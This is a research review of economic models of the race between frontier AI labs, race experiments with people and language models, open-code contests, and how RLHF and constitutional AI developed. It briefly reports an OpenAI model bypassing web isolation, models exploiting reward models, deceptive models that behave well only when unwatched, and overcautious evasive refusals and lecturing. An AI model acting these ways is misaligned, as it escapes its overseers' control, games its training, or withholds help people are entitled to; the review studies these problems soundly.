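*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race between labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its total computing power, *K*, doubles every six months.

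If a lab puts a share *x* of its computing power into capability research, capability grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

The term φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models speed up research. The square root means that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace. Meanwhile the lab accumulates safety knowledge, *S*, which reduces the monthly hazard of catastrophe:

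hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and *k* is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. The total hazard over the takeoff is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

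A lab that slows down has more time to learn before it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer at that level. Gan calls the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay "the value of a month." A lab keeps slowing down as long as that value exceeds a hurdle, which depends on who makes the decision.

Under a common rule that sets every lab's research share to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate, *r*, or 0.25%. For each of *N* racing labs, it is

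*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard that its speed adds. The rest of the formula comes from competition for a commercial prize, which makes up a share π of the industry's final value. The parameter κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. With three labs, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the benefit is at least 33 times what the common rule requires.

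| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

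The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets κ so that they choose this split. The model produces the 69 months as a result, because labs almost completely stop capability research and rely on growth in computing power to make any progress.

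For a monopoly, *N* is one, which removes the contest from the formula and leaves a hurdle of *r*, the same as under the common rule. A single lab with the same values as the private ones would therefore also take 69 months, because it would have nobody to beat and would bear all of the hazard itself.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Racing labs have two reasons to go faster than the common rule allows. They want the prize, and they consider only part of the danger. Gan removes one reason at a time, and the answer depends on which one is removed first.

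At a 75% probability of catastrophe, removing the prize contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but only 39% of the original gap if labs already count all of the hazard from their own research. The average is 65%. Each motive strengthens the other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard is more willing to take risks for the prize.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which is Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, for an average of 44%. So at this lower full-speed risk, the labs' neglect of danger to one another explains more of the gap than the prize does.

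The calibration fails when the risk is below about 11.8%, because no value of κ then makes labs choose to put half of their computing power into research. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the figure in the model, but someone who thinks the risk is that small can't use these results. The calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months.

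### Publishing every capability finding

Like a monopoly, an ideal form of open source would remove the race. Every lab would publish all of its capability findings immediately, so all labs would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models, so a lab that sped up would face all of the hazard it added. Gan shows that the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone setting a limit.

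This result applies to capability findings. Publishing only safety findings would leave the labs' private leads intact. The ideal is close to Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040* that makes all AI research public, although in Plan A governments also delay superintelligence directly.

In practice, labs can publish late or keep some research private, and either brings the race back. A lab keeps its head start until it publishes, and with κ at 0.075, a six-month lead multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.6. Labs also have the most reason to hide the findings that would give them the biggest lead. Published findings reach foreign developers as well, which Gan leaves out of the model. A government worried about China would probably object to publication for that reason alone, even if it wanted its own companies to slow down.

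### The White House accord

In September 2026, the companies had a chance to agree on a common rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing AI capabilities development so safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

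Its wording covers something else. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through its four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and are meant to stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
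- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. According to webindia123, the signatories accepted that the measures might eventually become law. None of the layers limits how fast a company develops its models, sets a minimum for safety research, or requires anyone to publish a method.

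The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already followed several of the accord's practices. It also notes that existing guardrails don't always work, citing an OpenAI model that had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

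Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would respond by putting the other 75% of their computing power into capability research. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

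The accord might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and labs kept their old research share, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61% to go faster, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

A promise to slow down would not hold in this model either. If one lab cut its research to the common-rule share, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would be 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three labs. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result, in which a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. Rivals slow down in both models in this case, but in Gan's they can also speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with the rest of what a lab stands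 to lose.

### When rivals slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh are less pessimistic about rivals. In their model, each of two firms can change its speed at any time, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, *g*, between zero and one. Both firms are safe while neither is above the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster that depends on how far the leader has gone. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

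A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at only *g*(α − β) if both keep pace with the threshold, but keeping pace avoids all danger. Two firms that start at the threshold therefore do better by pacing than by racing forever if the effective hazard of racing exceeds the growth they give up, (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, if racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), pacing is better once the hazard exceeds 10% a year.

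Even if both firms would do better by pacing, either may still cheat. Of the two patterns, only racing can last when the hazard is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. In between, either can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Two firms could then be stuck in a race that neither wants, and a credible announcement or a White House meeting might be enough to shift them to pacing. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety research almost keeps up with the maximum speed of development.

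Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its internal models until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about capabilities raises the danger, but in their model teams choose only once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can only respond by taking less care. When firms can keep adjusting their speed, information also lets them detect cheating and retaliate. This second case seems closer to the present industry, where companies release models every few months.

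This model weakens the argument that only a monopoly can prevent racing. Private firms may restrain themselves if they see enough danger to their own profits and can observe each other's progress. But firms that underestimate the danger will behave as if it were low, and so would a government lab that made the same mistake.

### Spillovers and underinvestment

Even firms that are not racing may do too little safety research, because much of its benefit goes to others, an effect economists call a spillover. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models costs $60 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of five labs. It is worth $200 million to the industry, yet no lab will pay for it alone. If each lab expects another to develop and publish it, they all wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study this kind of free-riding alongside early deployment. The two problems are related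 because a firm that launches early can save the cost of its own safety work and adopt a rival's method later.

A lab that controlled all five frontier models would fund the method because it would receive the whole $200 million. Even a private monopoly would have this advantage, but state ownership could add another. The public gains from avoiding accidents that cost a company little, so a government that counted those gains would fund work that no company would find profitable. Benefits to other countries would still be a spillover, and a state lab that classified its methods would prevent most of them.

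Rivals have other ways to solve the problem. In the example, each could pay $12 million towards a joint project. The regular meetings under the White House accord could lead to such a project, although Gan cites a law firm's warning that setting standards together may raise antitrust concerns. The government could also fund the research through grants and require publication, leaving the companies separate.

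Keeping a method secret makes it more profitable to develop but stops other labs from using it. If a method only prevents catastrophe, and a failure at any lab would ruin all of them, a lab gains when its rivals use the method, so it has a selfish reason to give it away once it exists. Labs are still tempted to wait for someone else to fund the work. Free-riding therefore reduces the amount of this research more than its spread. For methods that also improve products, the larger problem is that labs don't share them.

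### When safety sells

Most of the race models treat safety as a cost that earns a firm nothing until it averts a catastrophe. RLHF is an exception to this assumption, since it made models both better behaved and easier to sell. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* likewise shows that competition can, in theory, raise safety spending.

The prospect of taking business from rivals drives the race for speed in the other models, but it can also lead competing labs to invest more in safety than a monopolist would. Suppose a company spends $10 million on making its AI agent less likely to delete customers' files and wins $30 million of profitable business from a competitor. A monopolist would already have that business, so it would make the same investment only if it brought in enough new customers or allowed a high enough price. A government lab with no customers would need some other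 reason to invest.

This works only for failures that customers notice, such as deleted files. Competition may therefore increase total safety spending while moving it towards visible problems. According to Basu, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the White House meeting that "Safety is how trust is earned". Safety does earn customers' trust, but a company can also earn it with a model that only seems safe.

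### One budget

The assumption that speed and safety draw on the same resources is most convincing for computing time. A chip that is training a larger model cannot also run an interpretability experiment. The assumption is less convincing for money, because investors give more to companies that are doing well. A firm whose new model sells can hire more researchers for both safety and capabilities.

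The assumption of a fixed pool for the whole industry is harder to defend. It implies that a state lab formed by a merger would inherit all of its predecessors' funding and staff. But private investors would have no reason to keep paying, so the government would have to replace their money, and some researchers might not want to join. Gan assumes the opposite, that each additional lab brings its own computing power. If each lab also adds its own hazard, individual labs can slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one lab to five in all the cases tested.

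Serving customers earns nothing in Gan's model, so a lab that could choose would move all of its customer computing into safety. Gan therefore fixes safety spending at 5% in the main results. Real companies need revenue, and their choice between serving customers and doing safety research could matter as much as the choice between safety and speed. The model can't show how competition affects the choice between customers and safety research.

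### Effort without discovery

The most serious limitation of these models for studying the pace of safety research is that they treat safety as something labs gain through effort. In Gan's calibration, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 units a month whether there is one lab or five, and whether they race or not. The common rule is safer only because researchers have longer to work before the most capable models arrive, and knowledge grows from 1.55 units after 18 months to 5.9 after 69. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, the safety threshold also rises at a fixed speed that neither firm can affect.

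The models show how competition changes the way labs divide resources between safety and capabilities, but they take the date of each discovery as given. They leave out the chance that five labs would try more approaches than one lab would, the risk that a single research director would choose the wrong approach, and the help that stronger AI models might give safety researchers. Gan's equations allow safety research to become more productive as capability rises, but the calibration holds that productivity constant. If it did rise with capability, an almost complete halt to capability research would be less attractive.

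The calibration can still show how much faster discovery would have to be under competition to make up for the race. The table treats a single lab as equivalent to the common rule, for the reason given earlier.

| Arrangement | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | As assumed | 75% |
| Three racing labs | Doubled | 44% |
| Single lab, free to delay | As assumed | 6% |
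| Single lab, free to delay | Reduced by a quarter | 7% |
| Single lab, at most 12 months' delay | As assumed | 47% |

A single lab that was a quarter less productive would still be far safer than racing labs that had doubled their productivity. On these numbers, even if a monopoly would slow safety research, there is little reason to oppose one. This conclusion depends on the lab taking years longer to build its models than the private labs it replaced would have, and on no one else building the same models in the meantime.

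### Foreign rivals

In the last row of the table, the lab can delay by only 12 months, perhaps because a foreign project is close behind. Its risk is then 47%, slightly higher than for three racing labs whose safety research is twice as productive. When the national lead is short, the speed of safety research matters again, and a monopoly that slowed it could do more harm than good.

The twelve-month limit is arbitrary, and the calculation leaves out any danger from the foreign project itself. RAND has built a mathematical model of the international race, in which countries decide whether to accelerate AGI by weighing the advantage of being first against dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. The results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration, although RAND cautions that the model does not capture the full complexity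 of the race.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, merging the American companies would leave a two-player game. The two sides might pace each other if both saw a high risk and could observe each other's progress. A secret state lab would make that harder, because each government would have to guess how far ahead the other's internal models were.

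## Experiments on racing and on early disclosure

Experiments with real people can test the economic models' assumptions about how developers respond to rivals. Two papers from 2026 describe how people, and then language models, behaved in a simplified AI race. An older experiment in computational biology varied when competitors had to reveal their work. Every group in these experiments included competitors, so none of the experiments compares rivals with a single lab.

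### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. When one player chose each, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

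Only winners risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, for a winner who had chosen unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time. The table gives the expected earnings of players who never change their strategy.

| Player's strategy | Opponent's strategy | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
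|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, a player does best by being safe against a safe opponent and unsafe against an unsafe one. Mutual safety and mutual risk-taking can therefore both last, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But real players could switch between safe and unsafe moves every round. Against someone who was always safe, a single unsafe move was enough to win by half a step, at a small fraction of the maximum risk.

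Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60%, and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the results did not support this. Their other registered hypotheses concerned general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, which did not predict unsafe choices.

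The researchers added the 10% treatment after the first results differed from the model's predictions. Players in it chose the unsafe option significantly more often in a simple comparison. However, the researchers ran the treatments largely one after another between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer significant in analyses that accounted for nationality and other characteristics, so these results provide little evidence that changing the personal risk changes how carefully people race.

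### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The findings from that search are exploratory, and a new experiment would need to confirm them.

The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent chose unsafe in the previous round. The factor was about 1.8 among players whose own last move was safe. In a model with a separate baseline for each pair, it fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

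The evidence on race position is weaker, and the paper's title overstates the effect of falling behind. When both players had just chosen safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the relationship reversed, and leaders were somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again.

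If companies copy each other in the same way, one careless or careful lab could lead the others to behave likewise. That would support Dziuda's hope that a firm that credibly commits to caution can slow its competitors. But the players saw their opponent's every move, position and accumulated risk, while companies know much less about each other's internal models.

The experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because nobody played without a rival. A lone player would presumably have won the prize with safe moves, but some people might still have chosen unsafe moves because they paid more in each round. The danger in the game also differs from an AI catastrophe, because a player who stayed half a step behind a reckless opponent was safe, whereas a company in that position could still suffer from its competitor's disaster.

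The game also involves no research. Players gain safety by moving more slowly and don't have to discover how to make anything safe. The results are therefore evidence about whether a lab would use the safety methods it has, or give up speed for them, but not about how soon it would find new ones.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player race. It came out a month after the paper on human players, and both researchers from the human experiment also worked on it. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

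The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose the unsafe option every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing the unsafe option to almost never choosing it. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time throughout.

For races with three to five players, the team used only the two OpenAI models, with copies of the same model playing each other.

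| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

Neither AI model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew, although the economic models might suggest that it would. This is a poor test of the economic models, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players. If everyone chose safe, each player gained 0.33 units a round with three players, gained nothing with four, and lost 0.2 with five. Each player's share of a tied prize also shrank, and the prompts got longer. There were only ten races for each combination of AI model, risk level and group size.

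The rise in GPT-5.4-nano's figure from 54% in the two-player race to 84% in the three-player race may not be due to the third player. Other things also changed between the two races, and Pham and colleagues did not run a matched two-player version.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. In the models tested for this, changing the description of a company executive from very cautious to very bold raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

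This makes the results weak evidence about company managers. They suggest that which players take part can matter more than how many there are. Adding players changed each model's rate by at most 11 points, while the two models' rates differed by at least 60 points at every group size. If laboratories differed as much, which lab's habits survived a merger would matter more than how many labs the government merged.

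### A contest with open and closed code

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports an experiment in which the whole task was research. The experiment ran on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for prizes. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write an algorithm that annotated a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately. An automatic test scored every submission.

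The 733 people who signed up included professional programmers and students from 69 countries. The researchers split them at random into three groups of similar skill. In the closed group, people could see one another's scores, but not one another's code until the two weeks were over. In the open group, everyone could read and reuse each program as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group worked under the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

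| | Closed until the end | Closed, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group put in less effort than the closed group. Fewer people took part, and those who did submitted about three programs each, compared with seven in the closed group. The 60% who answered a survey reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1. Boudreau and Lakhani had expected this, because people have less reason to work hard on something that a competitor can copy at once.

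But the prizes also differed. In the open group, half the money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used, which halved the prizes for the best final programs. The experiment therefore tested openness together with one way of sharing rewards, and a different split might have kept more people working.

The open group did less work but produced the best program by a wide margin. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 programs each. Reuse did not help everyone, as the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's. For safety research, the best result may matter more than the median if every lab can adopt it.

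Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the open group's higher performance. They ran each set of rules only once, so one exceptional programmer could have decided the outcome. The other high scores in the open group are weak evidence against this, because the other programmers could build on that programmer's work.

### Whether openness narrowed the search

The open group tried 19 approaches (distinct combinations of ten basic techniques) and the closed group tried 27. Lower turnout in the open group probably explains some of the gap, since both groups produced about 0.6 approaches per active participant. Openness might have reduced variety simply by discouraging people from taking part.

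The open group also showed signs of convergence. Its members each tried 1.67 approaches on average, compared with 1.96 in the closed group. By a standard measure of concentration, the open group's submissions were equivalent to an even spread over about seven approaches, compared with about ten for the closed group. Every submission from the open group used an approach whose best score was above the median for all approaches in the experiment.

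Convergence was useful here because everyone could see from the automatic score which approaches worked. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research for policymakers, concludes that early disclosure is probably more useful when people already know an effective solution. It suggests that when nobody does, disclosing results only at the end could encourage a wider variety of ideas. Boudreau and Lakhani also worry that early disclosure could lock researchers into an inferior approach.

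Safety research includes both kinds of problem. A team that wants a filter to catch more known attacks can measure its progress much as the programmers did. There is no comparable score for whether a model would still behave well if it were sure that nobody was watching. Constant publication could push researchers working on that problem towards whatever scores best on an imperfect test.

Even so, publication could be worth some loss of variety. In the earlier example with five approaches, when rivals published half of their successes, the chance that every lab had a method was 41%. Suppose that publishing everything cut the number of approaches to three, a larger proportional drop than in the contest. The chance that anyone found a method would fall from 67% to 49%, but the chance that every lab had one would rise from 41% to 49%.

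The mixed group's results suggest a possible compromise. It tried almost as many approaches as the closed group, produced a better top program and had the highest median of the three groups. Rival labs could copy this by publishing after a delay, and a state lab could keep its teams apart for the first few months. Both policies are worth testing, but one trial is not enough evidence to adopt either.

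The contest compared individuals competing for prizes who shared their code with others who did not, so it did not test a state monopoly. A single lab could let all its staff read each other's code, as in the open group, but would pay them salaries whether or not a colleague copied them. That might prevent the drop in effort, or salaried staff might work less hard than contestants do. The programmers also faced no trade-off between speed and safety, and nothing they published could help a competitor build something dangerous. Publishing AI safety research can carry that risk, because some safety methods, such as RLHF, also make models more capable.

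### AI agents as researchers

Researchers have since tried similar sharing among AI agents. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes "laboratories" of agents that searched for better ways to prompt a model to solve math problems. Laboratories that exchanged reports through a shared server progressed faster than isolated ones and raised accuracy on a standard test by 13.7% relative to the baseline. Copying gives an AI agent no reason to work less, so the loss of effort seen in the TopCoder contest may matter less as agents do more of the research, though agents could still converge on the same ideas.

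In 2026, Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on alignment research. The copies could share findings in a forum and get a score for each idea. To keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas, Anthropic gave each a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A state lab could do the same with its agents and human teams if its managers were willing to keep funding the less promising starting points.

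## How RLHF and constitutional AI were developed

RLHF for modern neural networks began in 2017 as a joint project between two competing labs, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind. Constitutional AI came five years later from Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded. Competing labs produced both methods, but this doesn't show that competition led them to do so.

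### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains software to repeat the actions that earn a reward. This works well when a programmer can write the reward as a formula, like the score in a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train software on goals that people can recognise but can't write down. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of software playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and picked the clip they preferred. The researchers used these choices to train the reward model, the part of RLHF that predicts what people prefer.

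Contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours giving feedback on each task. They judged less than 1% of what the software did, yet it learned most of the tasks. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to define in a formula.

The reward model gives each clip a score, *r*. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

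*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the person chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The reward model's loss for each comparison is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability it gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way.

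University researchers had published the basic idea years earlier. Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour and colleagues for the overall approach and Wilson and colleagues for the method of asking for comparisons. Christiano's team made the approach work with large neural networks and on much harder tasks.

### From games to language models

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he hoped to have a version of RLHF for language models by the first half of 2018. He and Alec Radford built a prototype in mid-2017, but the language models of the time were weak and the results did not justify a larger project. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built a bigger team, which had to develop much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were still creating GPT-2.

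In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they had used 5,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue a text in a given style. People preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. For summaries, the team used 60,000 comparisons and got what it called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked these summaries, perhaps because they could check a copied sentence quickly. The model had learned to produce what the labellers preferred, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. On one of the summary tasks, labellers choosing the best of four options agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

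A model can also exploit flaws in the reward model by producing strange text that happens to score well. To limit this, Ziegler and colleagues borrowed a penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used earlier to tune models of music and dialogue. The full reward for an answer is

*R* = *r* − β × ln(π / π₀),

where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose answers A and B score 2 and 1 again, and β is 0.5. If training has made A 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 20, or about 1.5. The net reward for A is then only 0.5, less than the reward of 1 for B if the probability of B hasn't changed.

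A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) dealt with the labelling problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. This OpenAI team gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. When comparing two summaries, labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the original posters' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. OpenAI released the data, which included more than 64,000 comparisons.

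In 2019, Böhm and colleagues, a university group, also trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings, though on a smaller scale than OpenAI. Their paper suggests that researchers would have extended the method to language even without OpenAI.

### Three assistants in 2022

In 2022, three companies used the method to build general assistants. OpenAI published first, in March. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to each prompt. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for reinforcement learning with the drift penalty. Most prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website.

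People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the training mostly taught the models to follow instructions. They wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, and much more when asked to be toxic. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3.

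Anthropic followed in April with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which collected separate data on helpfulness and harm. Some crowdworkers asked the model for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to draw out harmful answers, for example by asking it to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one so that training could steer away from it. OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT for harmlessness in this way. Anthropic also retrained its models about once a week on fresh feedback, which improved both the models and the data.

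DeepMind presented its assistant, Sparrow, in September 2022 in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. They showed a participant one rule, asked the participant to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and trained a separate reward model to predict violations. Participants succeeded in 8% of conversations. Asking about one rule at a time told the researchers which kinds of failure they still had to fix, whereas a general preference for one answer over another does not reveal the reason.

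### How constitutional AI works

Anthropic's first assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Its goals were also hard to inspect, since nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human choices. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to solve both problems in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) by replacing the human labels for harmlessness with 16 written principles.

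The first phase starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. The researchers give it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answers, criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. It repeats the criticism and rewriting until there are four revisions. The researchers then train a fresh model to produce the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

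In the second phase, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model gave the probability that each answer better fit a given principle. The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI judgements with 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the combined data and then used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Constitutional AI therefore extended RLHF and still depended on human labels for helpfulness, one of its two aims.

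Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation and judged the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models that Anthropic had trained with human labels for harmlessness. The constitutional models almost never gave evasive answers.

The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Anthropic told the crowdworkers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objections. The older kind of model was trained on human labels collected when workers had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. New human labels might have closed some of the gap, but collecting them takes time and money, and changing a written principle takes almost none of either.

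That difference can speed up research, because a team can test another idea of good behaviour by rewriting the principles and generating new labels, without hiring anyone. Bai and colleagues warned that easier training would also help people who want to build harmful systems, and that developers might deploy models that few people had tested.

Models trained too long with constitutional AI lectured users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The models' criticisms of their own answers were often wrong or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. Larger models did about as well when they skipped the criticism, so the criticisms were not a reliable account of why an answer improved.

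### Reuse and rival methods

Google tested the central idea nine months later. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback did about as well as human feedback for summaries and for helpful and harmless conversation. AI feedback could improve a model even when it came from an exact copy of the model being trained. Using the AI's scores directly worked better than using a reward model.

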